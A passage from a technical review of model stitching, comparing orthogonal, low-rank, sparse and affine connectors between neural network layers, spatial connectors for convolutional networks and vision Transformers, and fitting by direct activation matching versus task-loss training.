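Failure is harder to interpret, for two reasons. The first is scale. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether similarity measures can pair up the corresponding layers of ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts. Choosing the layer with the smallest affine direct-matching error gave the right one 92.5% of the time, but choosing by Procrustes distance, which is the minimum of the squared error above, did so only 19.2% of the time. The low score is more likely due to the Procrustes distance having no scale factor than to the restriction to orthogonal maps, because CKA, which ignores only rotations, reflections and overall scale, reached 96.1% in the same test. If $A$ is an exactly rotated copy of $B$ at twice the size, the distance is $4b+b-4b=b$, where $b=\|B\|_F^2$, which is the same as the distance from $B$ to a layer that always outputs zero.

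The other reason is that the Procrustes formula minimises squared distance, and the orthogonal map with the smallest squared distance need not be the one that works best. In *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) took two image networks trained on very different views of CIFAR-100, in which edge maps had replaced 85% of the images. A direct Procrustes map between the two performed poorly. They then fitted an orthogonal map from each network into a space shared with several ordinary networks, and sent activations from one network to the other through that space. Accuracy rose steadily as they added more networks. Chaining two orthogonal maps gives another orthogonal map, so the direct Procrustes map was not the best orthogonal connector between the two networks.

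### Connectors that are only nearly orthogonal

The Procrustes formula solves direct matching only. Task-loss training has no such formula, and an ordinary gradient step moves the matrix off the set of orthogonal matrices. A common remedy is to add a penalty such as

$$\lambda\,\|Q^\top Q-I\|_F^2$$

to the loss. The penalty makes stretching expensive without forbidding it. Suppose the target is three times a source neuron with mean 0 and variance 1. The only orthogonal maps on a single neuron multiply by 1 or −1, so the best $R^2$ is $1-4/9$, or about 0.56. Minimising the squared error plus $(q^2-1)^2$ gives a multiplier $q$ of about 1.29 and an $R^2$ of 0.68. With a penalty ten times as heavy, $q$ is about 1.05.

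Connectors trained with an orthogonality penalty, including those of Almudévar and Ortega, can still stretch the representation. The amount of stretching depends on the penalty's weight and on how much stretching lowers the task loss. It can be measured directly from the singular values of the trained matrix, which would all be 1 if the matrix were exactly orthogonal.

The alternative is to construct $Q$ so that it is always orthogonal. The matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative) is always orthogonal, so gradient descent can adjust the skew-symmetric matrix freely. The exponential produces only rotations, so including reflections requires multiplying it by a fixed reflection.

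### Limiting the rank

For direct matching, computing the best connector of rank $k$ is called reduced-rank regression, and it takes two steps. The errors of the unrestricted fit $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}$ are perpendicular to everything that a linear map of $A$ can produce, so for any $M$

$$\|AM-B\|_F^2=\|AM-AM_{\mathrm{LS}}\|_F^2+\|AM_{\mathrm{LS}}-B\|_F^2.$$

The second term is fixed. The first is smallest when $AM$ is the best rank-$k$ approximation of $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}$, which the SVD supplies. If $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}=USV^\top$ and $V_k$ contains the first $k$ columns of $V$, the answer is

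$$M_k=M_{\mathrm{LS}}V_kV_k^\top.$$

The connector therefore keeps the $k$ directions in which the predicted target activations vary most. When training on the task loss, a researcher can write $M$ as the product of a tall matrix with $k$ columns and a wide matrix with $k$ rows, and train both.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two at ranks 4, 8 and 16 on Tiny-10, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Task-loss training gave higher accuracy at the same rank, and they saw similar results on ResNet-20. An extreme case shows why. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances of 100 and 1, and the receiving part uses only the second to choose between two equally common classes. For self-stitching at rank 1, the two objectives choose opposite connectors:

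| Fitting method | Direction kept | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-rank regression | first | 99% | chance |
| Task-loss training | second | 1% | same as the intact network |

A low-rank direct match can therefore score poorly even when the networks need no more than $k$ shared directions, if those directions have low variance. Csiszárik and colleagues make the same point about similarity measures such as SVCCA, which first discard each layer's low-variance directions. A good score from a task-trained connector shows that $k$ numbers from the source are enough for this receiving part to perform this task. The source layer may still hold much other information that the task doesn't require.

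### Sparse connectors

A sparse connector builds each target neuron from only a few source neurons. The usual way to find one is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $M$:

$$\min_M\ \|AM-B\|_F^2+\alpha\sum_{i,j}|m_{ij}|.$$

This problem generally needs an iterative search, but it has a closed-form solution when the source columns are perpendicular and have length 1. In that case, each entry of the least-squares matrix moves towards zero by $\alpha/2$, and entries smaller than $\alpha/2$ in absolute value become exactly zero. With $\alpha=0.4$, for example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.

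Sparse connectors, unlike the other families, test whether individual neurons correspond, because rotating the source can turn a sparse connector into a dense one. In the sparsest case, a permutation of 64 neurons, each column has one nonzero entry and 98% of all entries are zero. The sparsity penalty also depends on each neuron's scale, because doubling a source neuron's activation halves the weight it needs and so lowers its penalty. Standardising the neurons first avoids this.

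Csiszárik and colleagues fitted sparse connectors between copies of Tiny-10 with penalties from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$, and set entries smaller than $10^{-4}$ to zero. With direct matching, accuracy collapsed when about 80 to 90% of the entries were zero. Training on the task loss still produced usable connectors at that sparsity. In a layer of 64 neurons, 80 to 90% sparsity still connects each target neuron to between 6 and 13 source neurons on average, far more than the single source neuron in a one-to-one pairing. They conclude that two such layers are typically not related by a matching of individual neurons.

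The L1 penalty removes some weights and shrinks the rest, as in the example above, where 0.9 became 0.7. Some of the collapse under direct matching may come from this shrinkage. Refitting the remaining weights without the penalty would separate the effect of shrinking weights from the effect of removing them.

### Model Alignment Search

All the connectors so far replace the target's entire activation vector. *Model Alignment Search* (MAS; Grant, 2025) tests a stricter condition, in which only part of the vector changes and the rest must not interfere. MAS converts each network's activations into shared coordinates using a separate matrix for each network, which is an orthogonal matrix times a single scale factor. The first $k$ coordinates are meant to hold everything that affects behaviour. Grant uses the matrix exponential to keep the orthogonal factor exactly orthogonal.

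The source and target networks process different inputs and produce activation vectors $h_f$ and $h_g$, written here as columns. MAS then swaps the first $k$ shared coordinates and converts the result back:

$$h'=Q_g^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_g h_g+D\,Q_f h_f\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere. From that point on, the target network should behave as the source network would have. Training covers the swaps in both directions and also swaps between two inputs within each network, which push irrelevant activity out of the first $k$ coordinates. The score is the share of held-out swaps that produce the right behaviour, in whichever direction is worse.

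If $k$ equals the full width, no part of $h_g$ remains and $h'=Q_g^{-1}Q_fh_f$. This is ordinary stitching with a scaled orthogonal connector, except that the maps in the two directions must be inverses of each other. Comparing ten networks in both directions also takes only ten MAS matrices, instead of 90 ordinary connectors, although Grant's experiments compare only two networks at a time.

The methods differed most clearly in recurrent networks with 128 hidden neurons, which read up to 20 object tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. MAS needed about four dimensions to transfer this behaviour, while an ordinary task-trained connector was almost perfect at rank 2.

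Grant explains the gap in two ways. An ordinary connector can use source activity that has no effect on the source network's own behaviour. It also needs to produce only one working activation pattern for each outcome, while the target network may normally use several. A two-neuron layer shows the second effect. Suppose the activations are $(0,0)$ when the answer is "no", and either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ when it is "yes". The receiving part answers "yes" if either neuron exceeds 0.5.

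For self-stitching, a rank-1 connector that outputs $(a_1+a_2,\,0)$ gets every answer right, but a one-dimensional swap does not. Replacing the first coordinate of $(0,1)$ with that of a "no" input leaves $(0,1)$, so the answer stays "yes" when it should become "no". Swapping along the diagonal fixes this case, but moving a "yes" into a "no" then gives $(0.5,0.5)$, which doesn't exceed the threshold. No other single direction passes every test, so MAS needs both dimensions, while stitching needs only one.

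A low MAS score is also ambiguous. When Grant compared the recurrent networks with small Transformers trained on the same counting task, the score for the hidden states was low, although CKA and RSA suggested more similarity. Earlier work had found that these Transformers recompute the count from the tokens at every step, so changing the hidden state at one step does not change later counts. The low score correctly reflects this, but the Transformer's hidden state may still encode the number. Grant also acknowledges that MAS does not guarantee that the swapped coordinates are free of irrelevant activity.

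### Orthogonal, linear and affine maps on the same pairs

Two papers written at about the same time compared these families directly, as ways of reusing one network's output layers with another network's encoder. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the output of each of their pretrained image and text encoders, then fed each classifier translated activations from the other encoders. They fitted each translation using anchors, which are inputs that both encoders had processed, with about as many anchors as the activations had dimensions. The table gives mean accuracies for six of their nine datasets. The first column of scores is for classifiers with their own encoders, and "orthogonalised" means a least-squares map with all its singular values reset to 1.

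| Dataset | Own encoder | Affine | Linear | Orthogonalised | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| TREC (text) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

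Without any translation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.16. Orthogonal maps, the narrowest family, do about as well as the broadest, so Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal map.

Unrestricted linear maps do worse than affine maps, and worse even than orthogonal maps, which are a subset of linear maps. The constant vector in affine maps cannot explain their advantage, because Maiorca and colleagues standardised every neuron to mean 0 and variance 1 on the anchors before fitting. This makes the best constant zero, so the linear and affine families have the same least-squares solution. The linear fit used the exact formula, which can fit noise with so few anchors, while the affine fit used gradient descent, which may well have stopped before doing so. The gap between 0.82 and 0.74 on TREC therefore probably reflects the fitting method rather than the family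 of maps.

The orthogonalised least-squares map did worse than Procrustes in every row, although both maps are orthogonal. Least squares divides by the variance of each source direction, so noisy, low-variance directions influence the final rotation as much as high-variance ones. Procrustes gives high-variance directions more weight. The two methods give the same rotation only when the source varies equally in all directions.

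Standardising also means that the full connector is not orthogonal in the original activations. It rescales each source neuron, rotates, and then rescales and shifts each target neuron. When Maiorca and colleagues scaled every activation vector to length 1 instead of standardising, the Procrustes score fell from 0.93 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.60 on DBpedia.

The other paper, *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, uses autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. Lähner and Moeller trained pairs of autoencoders on MNIST's handwritten digits from different random starts, then passed one network's codes through a map and into the other network's decoder. Their rigid maps can rotate, reflect and shift, while their linear maps can also stretch but cannot shift. The table shows the reconstruction error on test images with each map fitted on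 the whole training set.

| Code length | Own encoder | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.549 |
| 50 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.485 |
| 150 | 0.472 | 0.487 | 0.474 |

The linear map was better at every length. At length 10, the rigid map added 0.190 to the error and the linear map only 0.035. With 50 anchors instead of the full training set, the linear map's error at that length rose only to 0.560. The rigid map's results varied more between the three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.079 compared with 0.012 for the linear map.

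Maiorca and colleagues ran a similar test with autoencoders and found a much smaller difference. On MNIST, the mean squared error of the translated codes was 0.08 for affine maps, 0.09 for linear maps and 0.10 for Procrustes, against 0.27 without translation. The reconstruction error was 0.02 for all three. The difference may be smaller because their codes had 500 dimensions, and Lähner and Moeller's gap shrinks as codes get longer. They had also standardised the codes, which may have reduced differences in overall scale that a rigid map cannot correct. Lähner and Moeller did not test rigid maps with one scale factor, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from scale and how much from uneven stretching.

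Both papers still find that autoencoders need more than orthogonal maps. A plausible reason is that a decoder has to reproduce the whole image, so an error in almost any direction of the code makes the reconstruction worse. A classifier can ignore most directions, so an orthogonal map only has to get the important ones right.

### Keeping distances or allowing for scale

Achara and colleagues argue that stitching should not distort a model's internal geometry, which favors orthogonal maps because they preserve distances and angles. An orthogonal map also cannot amplify a faint direction, and its inverse is its transpose. If each model $m$ has an orthogonal map $\Omega_m$ into a shared space, the map from model $n$ to model $m$ is $\Omega_n\Omega_m^\top$, and going through a third model gives the same result. But the stitching experiments offered to support this argument compare orthogonal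 methods with one another, so they do not show that stretching does harm. For retrieval, where the aim is to find the matching item in another model's space, Achara and colleagues found that strict orthogonality hurt performance.

The argument for affine maps is that training does not fix the scale of a representation. This is true of a ReLU neuron, as explained earlier, and of an autoencoder, which can stretch one axis of its code if the decoder undoes the change. Two networks could therefore compute the same function and still fail a test that allows only orthogonal maps.

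Maiorca and colleagues tested the effect of scale by setting the activations at one layer to length 1, multiplying them all by the same number and measuring performance. Small classifiers with ReLU or tanh neurons were largely insensitive to the multiplier, and so was the language model RoBERTa once the multiplier exceeded a threshold. One reason is that multiplying the input of a linear classifier without constant terms by a positive number multiplies all its class scores equally, so the top class stays the same. These results give some support for adding one scale factor to the orthogonal maps. The experiment did not test stretching some directions more than others, which can change the top class.

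A high score under an orthogonal map does not prove that two representations are equal either. Maiorca and colleagues used news articles with pictures to connect text encoders to classifiers trained on image encodings. With a Procrustes map fitted on 2,000 anchors, some of these classifiers did better on the translated text encodings than on image encodings. The text encoders evidently carried more information about the topic than the image encoders, and the orthogonal map preserved it.

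Fitting both an orthogonal and an affine connector to the same pair of networks is more useful than choosing one in advance. If the affine connector works and the orthogonal one with a scale factor does not, the singular values of the affine matrix help locate the difference. A few outlying values suggest that one network has enlarged or suppressed particular directions. Very large values in directions where the source hardly varies more likely mean that the connector has fitted noise.

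## Connectors for images and token sequences

The formulas in the previous section treat a layer's activations as one vector, which can be very long in an image network. A convolutional layer computes a set of features, called channels, at every position of a grid. With 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, it produces 65,536 activations, so an unrestricted linear map between two such layers has about 4.3 billion weights (65,536²), nearly 400 times as many as a whole ResNet-18. The usual connector for these layers, a 1×1 convolution, has 4,096 weights.

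### One map for every position

A 1×1 convolution works on one grid position at a time. It takes the 64 channel values there, forms 64 weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each, and writes the results to the same position in the output. It then repeats this at the other 1,023 positions with the same weights and constants. If the row vector $a_p$ holds the source's channel values at position $p$, the output is

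$$t_p=a_pM+c\quad\text{for every position }p.$$

Suppose there are two channels, and $M$ replaces them with their sum and difference. A position with values $(2,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$, and one with values $(0,4)$ becomes $(4,-4)$. Neither result depends on the other position's values.

The formulas for least squares, Procrustes and the rest still apply if the activation table has one row per position of each image instead of one row per image. Williams and colleagues rearrange convolutional activations this way before a Procrustes fit. With one long row per image, the matrix decomposition in that fit would take about a billion times as much computation for a 32 by 32 grid, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of columns.

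The rearrangement also let Balogh and Jelasity fit a direct match from only 100 images. On a 32 by 32 grid, 100 images give 102,400 rows, while each target channel needs only 64 weights and a constant. Neighbouring positions look alike, so these rows hold less information than the same number of independent rows would. An unrestricted map would have only 100 rows for estimating 65,536 weights per target activation, and could fit almost any target values.

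The table gives the number of weights, without constants, for several connectors between two layers of this size.

| Connector | Source positions that affect one output position | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution | the same position | 4,096 |
| 3×3 convolution | a 3 by 3 neighbourhood | 36,864 |
| 9×9 convolution | a 9 by 9 neighbourhood | 331,776 |
| A separate map at each position | the same position | 4,194,304 |
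| Unrestricted linear map | all positions | 4,294,967,296 |

Sharing one map across positions reduces the number of parameters and also suits convolutional networks. The next convolution uses the same weights at every position, so it can undo a mixing of the channels only if that mixing is also the same at every position. A connector with a separate map at each position would correct differences that the target network could not correct by changing its own weights.

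### Why shuffled positions count as a difference

If each image's activations are stored as one long row, shuffling a layer's grid positions in the same way for every image only reorders the columns of the activation table. CKA ignores column order, so it gives the shuffled layer a similarity of exactly 1 with the original. Bansal and colleagues object that the shuffle destroys the spatial structure, which should count against the representation. Stitching can detect this damage because a 1×1 connector cannot move anything between positions, so it cannot undo the shuffle.

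A strip of four positions with one channel shows how. One image produces $(1,1,0,0)$ and another $(1,0,1,0)$. The receiving part finds the largest sum of two neighbouring values and outputs "adjacent" if it exceeds 1.5. The largest sums are 2 and 1, so it distinguishes the images. Swapping the two middle positions turns each image's activations into the other's. A 1×1 connector can only replace each value $v$ by $mv+c$, with the same $m$ and $c$ at every position. After the swap and the connector, every neighbouring pair in the first image sums to $m+2c$. The second image also contains such a pair, so its largest sum is at least as high, whatever $m$ and $c$ are. If the first image is labelled "adjacent", the second is too, so no 1×1 connector can get both right.

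The result depends on the receiving part using the arrangement of positions. If it first averaged over all positions, as a ResNet does just before its final linear layer, the shuffle would not affect its output and the stitching penalty would be zero.

Similarity measures can take the grid into account too. Williams and colleagues define a distance that allows an orthogonal map over the channels but only lets the grid shift as a whole. On a toy dataset of handwritten digits, it separated shuffled images from intact ones, which distances that flatten each image into one long row could not do. When they compared convolutional layers from pairs of networks and tried every shift, the best shift was usually close to zero. A position in one network therefore tends to correspond to the same position in the other, as the 1×1 connector assumes.

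Almudévar and Ortega left convolutional networks out of their comparison of CKA with direct matching because the measures would have used different criteria for treating two representations as the same. Their 1×1 connectors preserved the spatial grid, while CKA and RSA did not take it into account.

### The same map for every token

A vision Transformer divides the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, or token. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the network then puts an extra class token at the front of the sequence and adds to every token a positional embedding, a learned vector that encodes the token's position. The output at the class token can serve as a summary of the whole image.

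The standard connector applies the same affine map to every token, including the class token. Bansal and colleagues used a 768 by 768 matrix for a Transformer that divides CIFAR-10 images into 64 patches. This matrix has 589,824 weights, whereas an unrestricted map over all 65 tokens (the 64 patches and the class token) would need about 2.5 billion.

The shuffling argument changes for vision transformers, because their tokens exchange information through attention, which does not depend on token order. In the standard design, position enters only through the embeddings added at the start, and each token carries it through the network. Reordering the patch tokens halfway through therefore leaves the final class token unchanged, and stitching would show no difference. Shuffling the patches before adding the embeddings does affect the output, because each patch then receives the wrong position.

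Token-wise maps have also been worse at identifying corresponding layers. In Balogh and Jelasity's layer-matching test, choosing the layer with the smallest direct-matching error was correct only 25.2% of the time for small vision Transformers, far less often than for ResNet-18s. CKA uses no connector, yet its accuracy fell almost as sharply, to 34.8%, so the connector's form is probably not the main cause.

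### Normalisation, folding and resizing

Bansal and colleagues place a batch normalisation layer on each side of the 1×1 convolution. For each channel, this layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(a)=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance in the current batch of images, so the result for one image depends on the others. At test time the layer uses fixed averages that it collected during training. For a channel with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, it then computes $0.5a-5$.

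At test time, each normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a fixed constant. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so a single 1×1 convolution could replace the whole block. Bansal and colleagues add the normalisation only because it helps gradient descent. However, the normalisation would matter in a test restricted to orthogonal maps, because the separate multipliers stretch some channels more than others.

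The connector can also be merged into a neighbouring layer. If the receiving part begins with a convolution that has a weight matrix $K_\delta$ for each offset $\delta$ in its kernel, replacing every $K_\delta$ by $MK_\delta$ has the same effect as applying $M$ first. The constant $c$ can be absorbed into that layer's own constant, except at the edges of the grid, where zero padding changes the constant needed. Bansal and colleagues chose their connectors so that the stitched network would have the same architecture as the target and its success could not come from an extra stage of computation.

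Folding the connector into a ResNet takes more care because each block adds its input to its output through a skip connection. The connector's output therefore reaches the rest of the network by two routes. Changing the first convolution corrects only one of them, so the skip connection needs the map $M$ too.

When the two grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity resize each source channel by bilinear interpolation before applying the 1×1 convolution. Each new value is a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. The order of the two steps makes no difference for an affine connector, because the interpolation weights add up to 1:

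$$\Big(\sum_i w_ia_i\Big)M+c=\sum_i w_i\,(a_iM+c).$$

With a nonlinear connector the order would matter.

Resizing can itself cause a stitch to fail. Halving a grid by bilinear interpolation averages each 2 by 2 block, so a checkerboard of 1s and −1s becomes zero everywhere. Anything the source encodes in that pattern is lost before it reaches the connector. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a learned convolution to shrink grids, which can preserve such a pattern but has at least four times as many weights as a 1×1 connector.

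### What larger kernels did and did not change

Bansal and colleagues tested whether restricting the connector to a 1×1 kernel hurts performance. They joined two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, using connectors with kernel sizes of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Kernel size barely affected the stitched network's error. The larger kernels were wide enough to use information from distant positions, since the last blocks of this network have a grid of only 4×4, where a 7×7 kernel can carry information from any position to any other.

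This is good evidence that two such networks do not need a connector that moves information between positions. But they had the same architecture and training data, so corresponding positions already covered the same part of the image. A 1×1 connector also came close to the target's own error, which left little room for larger kernels to do better.

The test would be more informative on a pair for which the 1×1 connector fails. Suppose the source's grid is shifted one position from the target's, perhaps because the two networks pad their images differently. A 1×1 connector cannot correct this shift, but a 3×3 kernel can, except at the grid's border. If the penalty disappeared with the 3×3 kernel, the layers would probably hold much the same content in slightly different places. A larger kernel can also compute new features, such as edges, so the improvement would need to be compared with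 that from an untrained source network.

### Joining a convolutional network to a Transformer

Bansal and colleagues warn that joining different architectures is "tricky" and requires a careful choice of connector. *NinaXander*, published five years later, describes stitching across architectures as a problem their work left open. A grid from a convolutional network has to become a sequence of tokens before a vision Transformer can use it. Resizing the grid to match the number of patches and listing its positions row by row produces the right format, but leaves two things undecided.

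The class token has no counterpart in the grid. The researcher could insert the class-token vector that the target network normally starts with, or compute one from the average of the grid. The starting vector is a reasonable substitute at an early join. At a later join, the class token would normally have already gathered information from the patches over several layers, and a fresh one has fewer layers left to do so.

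Position can also cause a mismatch. The connector applies the same transformation at every position, so it turns identical source vectors into identical tokens. Two patches of plain blue sky might give the same vector in the source network, while the target network would normally receive two different tokens because their positional embeddings differ. The connector cannot supply this difference unless the source activations encode position. The researcher can add the target's positional embeddings after the connector, but the target's earlier layers would normally have transformed those embeddings before they reached the join.

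*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a similar join in full. It connects a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to a network that scores finished images, such as one based on the vision Transformer CLIP. The diffusion model is also a Transformer, but its tokens form a grid of a different size. The connector applies a 1×1 convolution, resizes the result bilinearly and adds a small nonlinear correction. The method then flattens the grid into tokens, puts a class token in front and adds positional embeddings.

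The stitched networks work well, but the method also trains the receiving part, so their success doesn't show that the frozen parts were compatible. The experiments use joins only within the first four blocks of the target. Further in, the error of the best linear match rose sharply, and the stitched network's predictions stayed much worse even after training. The experiments don't show whether this is because the representations differ at that depth or because this form of connector is unsuitable there.

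Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ReStNet*, joined the early layers of ResNet-18 to the later layers of Swin-Ti, a Transformer, and kept both parts frozen. The connector was a convolution followed by flattening. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the stitched network reached 99.72% accuracy with about 30,000 trained weights, compared with 97.78% for ResNet-18 alone and 99.49% for Swin-Ti alone.

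This shows that a simple connector can join the two kinds of network, but it is weak evidence that their representations are alike. The stitched network has 26.74 million parameters and all of ResNet-18 has only 11.18 million, so more than 15 million must come from Swin-Ti, and probably many more. Such a large receiving part may need only fairly generic early features, and Wang and colleagues report no test with an untrained ResNet-18 as the source. Stitching into Swin-Ti also avoids the two hardest choices, because Swin-Ti has no class token and represents position inside its attention layers instead of adding embeddings to the tokens.

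Neither experiment compares several spatial forms of connector on the same frozen pair of networks, so neither measures how often the form changes the verdict. Almudévar and Ortega avoided the problem by comparing convolutional networks only with each other, so that structural mismatches could not be mistaken for differences in representation.

For a single pair of networks, self-stitching can estimate how much accuracy is lost in converting the tokens. The researcher takes the target network's own patch tokens at the join, resizes them to the source's grid and back, adds the substitute class token, and runs the target's remaining layers on the result. If accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, the conversion alone can cause that drop, so a stitched network that scores 50% is no evidence that the two representations are incompatible.

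## Training on the task compared with matching activations directly

After choosing the form of the connector, a researcher can find its weights by training it on the task loss or by matching activations directly. The two methods can give very different connectors for the same pair of networks, and the stitched network may work well with one and fail with the other.

### Both procedures step by step

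Csiszárik and colleagues carried out direct matching in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the early layers of both networks and store the activations in the tables $A$ and $B$.
2. Compute the best affine connector from the two tables with the least-squares formula given earlier.
3. Put the connector between the source layers and the receiving part, and measure accuracy on test images.

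The receiving part plays no role until the last step. In task-loss training it takes part throughout:

1. Choose a starting connector, usually the least-squares one from direct matching.
2. Run a batch of 128 images through the source layers, the connector and the receiving part to get class probabilities.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between these probabilities and either the true labels or the target network's own outputs.
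4. Pass the gradient back through the receiving part and adjust the connector's weights.
5. Repeat for 30 passes over the training set.

In their trials, training always levelled off before the 30th pass, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, worked significantly better than plain stochastic gradient descent.

| | Direct matching | Task loss, target's outputs | Task loss, true labels |
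|---|---|---|---|
| Needs labels | no | no | yes |
| Runs the target's early layers | yes | yes | no |
| Runs the receiving part during fitting | no | yes | yes |
| Method for an affine connector | exact formula | gradient descent | gradient descent |

Direct matching takes much less compute than training on the task. Balogh and Jelasity needed one pass over 100 images for it, whereas 30 epochs of task-loss training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 1.5 million forward and backward passes. Task-loss training is still manageable for small networks. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted about 20,000 connectors, and report that training and testing each one generally took under ten minutes for Tiny-10 and under fifteen for ResNet-20.

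Direct matching saves more computation when the networks are large or there are many joins. Mai and colleagues note that it lets a researcher store both networks' activations once and then fit the connector without running either network again. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, point out that it can also fit many connectors in the same pass, because each connector's error is measured at its own join. Task training fits a connector through its effect on the final output, so fitting connectors individually takes a separate pass for each. Guijt and colleagues used direct matching to fit all the connectors between two medical image networks in about 47 minutes.

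Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched language models together in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They rejected task-loss training because they considered it unnecessarily compute-intensive. Instead, they fitted affine connectors in both directions by squared error, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. Feeding GPT-2 small's activations into the later layers of GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 2.77 for the intact medium model and 3.07 for the small one. Gemma 2 did worse. Joining the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the intact smaller model and 2.36 for the larger one. These losses don't show how much of the gap task-loss training would have closed.

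### True labels or the target network's outputs

The two versions of task-loss training differ in what they treat as an error. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to those scores is

$$h(x)-y\quad\text{for true labels,}\qquad h(x)-g(x)\quad\text{for the target's outputs,}$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

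Suppose the target network and the stitched network both give a picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If a change to the connector raises the stitched network's probability for "cat" to 0.9, its cross-entropy loss on the true label falls from 0.36 to 0.11, but its loss on the target's outputs rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Training on labels therefore favors a connector that improves on the target's predictions, while training on the target's outputs favors one that reproduces its uncertainty and errors. A connector that reproduces the target's activations exactly always minimizes the loss on outputs, but may not minimize the loss on labels.

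Csiszárik and colleagues found a high correlation between the two versions. This is probably because a well-trained classifier gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on most training images, so the two objectives are nearly the same.

The choice between fitting a connector to true labels and fitting it to the target network's outputs matters most when the fitting data includes images that the source and target networks treat differently. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues adjust random noise until the source network represents it almost exactly as it represents a given training image. They then fit the connector on these artificial images. With true labels, this changes little, because the connector receives nearly the same activations and the same labels as before. With the target's outputs, the target network has to process the artificial image itself,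 and it may respond quite differently than it does to the original. Agreement on real test images then falls if the two networks ignore different features of an image.

### The 2021 comparison

Csiszárik and colleagues compared direct matching with task-loss training on three kinds of convolutional network, averaging over 10 runs. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture but different starting weights. Tiny-10 and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 images, and Inception V1 predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces in the CelebA dataset.

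Connectors trained on the task loss came close to the target's accuracy at almost every layer of ResNet-20. Even the worst join, after the first convolution, reached a relative accuracy of 80% (about 74% of images correct, compared with 92% for the intact network). On Tiny-10, these connectors did not collapse at any layer. Direct matching did clearly worse overall and collapsed at several layers, although it worked fairly well in the early and middle blocks of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10.

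The Inception scores need more careful interpretation, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already achieves a relative accuracy of 87.63%. The last two columns of the table rescale the scores so that this strategy scores 0 and the intact target network scores 1. The target was always a CelebA network.

| Source network | Layer | Direct matching | Task loss | Direct, rescaled | Task, rescaled |
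|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3b | 98.73% | 99.86% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 5b | 99.92% | 100.08% | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3b | 95.90% | 99.62% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 4d | 93.45% | 98.42% | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 5b | 95.57% | 97.02% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The choice between direct matching and task-loss training hardly matters when both networks are trained on CelebA. When the source network is trained on ImageNet instead, direct matching at layer 4d loses more than half of the target network's advantage over the simple strategy, while task-loss training loses about an eighth.

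Task-loss training started from the least-squares connector, which already minimizes squared error on the fitting data, so any change to the weights could only increase that error. At layer 3 of Tiny-10, the cross-entropy and the $R^2$ both fell, so the stitched network got better at the task as its activations moved further from the target's.

A similar trade-off appears in language models. Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, replaced several consecutive layers of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model with an affine map. The map connects layers within one network rather than stitching two together, but the choice of objective is the same. Training it on next-token loss gave a loss 0.19 lower than training it to reproduce the skipped layers' output, or about 21% more probability for the correct token. On text from a different distribution, the map trained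 to reproduce the output did better in all nine comparisons. The advantage of task-loss training can therefore depend on testing the connector on the kind of data used to fit it.

### Why matching activations can be too strict

Athanasiadis and colleagues call direct matching "penalizing" because it counts even errors that don't affect the receiving part's output. They call matching only the outputs "forgiving".

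The overall $R^2$ also gives more weight to some target neurons than to others. If target neuron $k$ has variance $v_k$ and the connector explains a share $R_k^2$ of it, then

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_k v_kR_k^2}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

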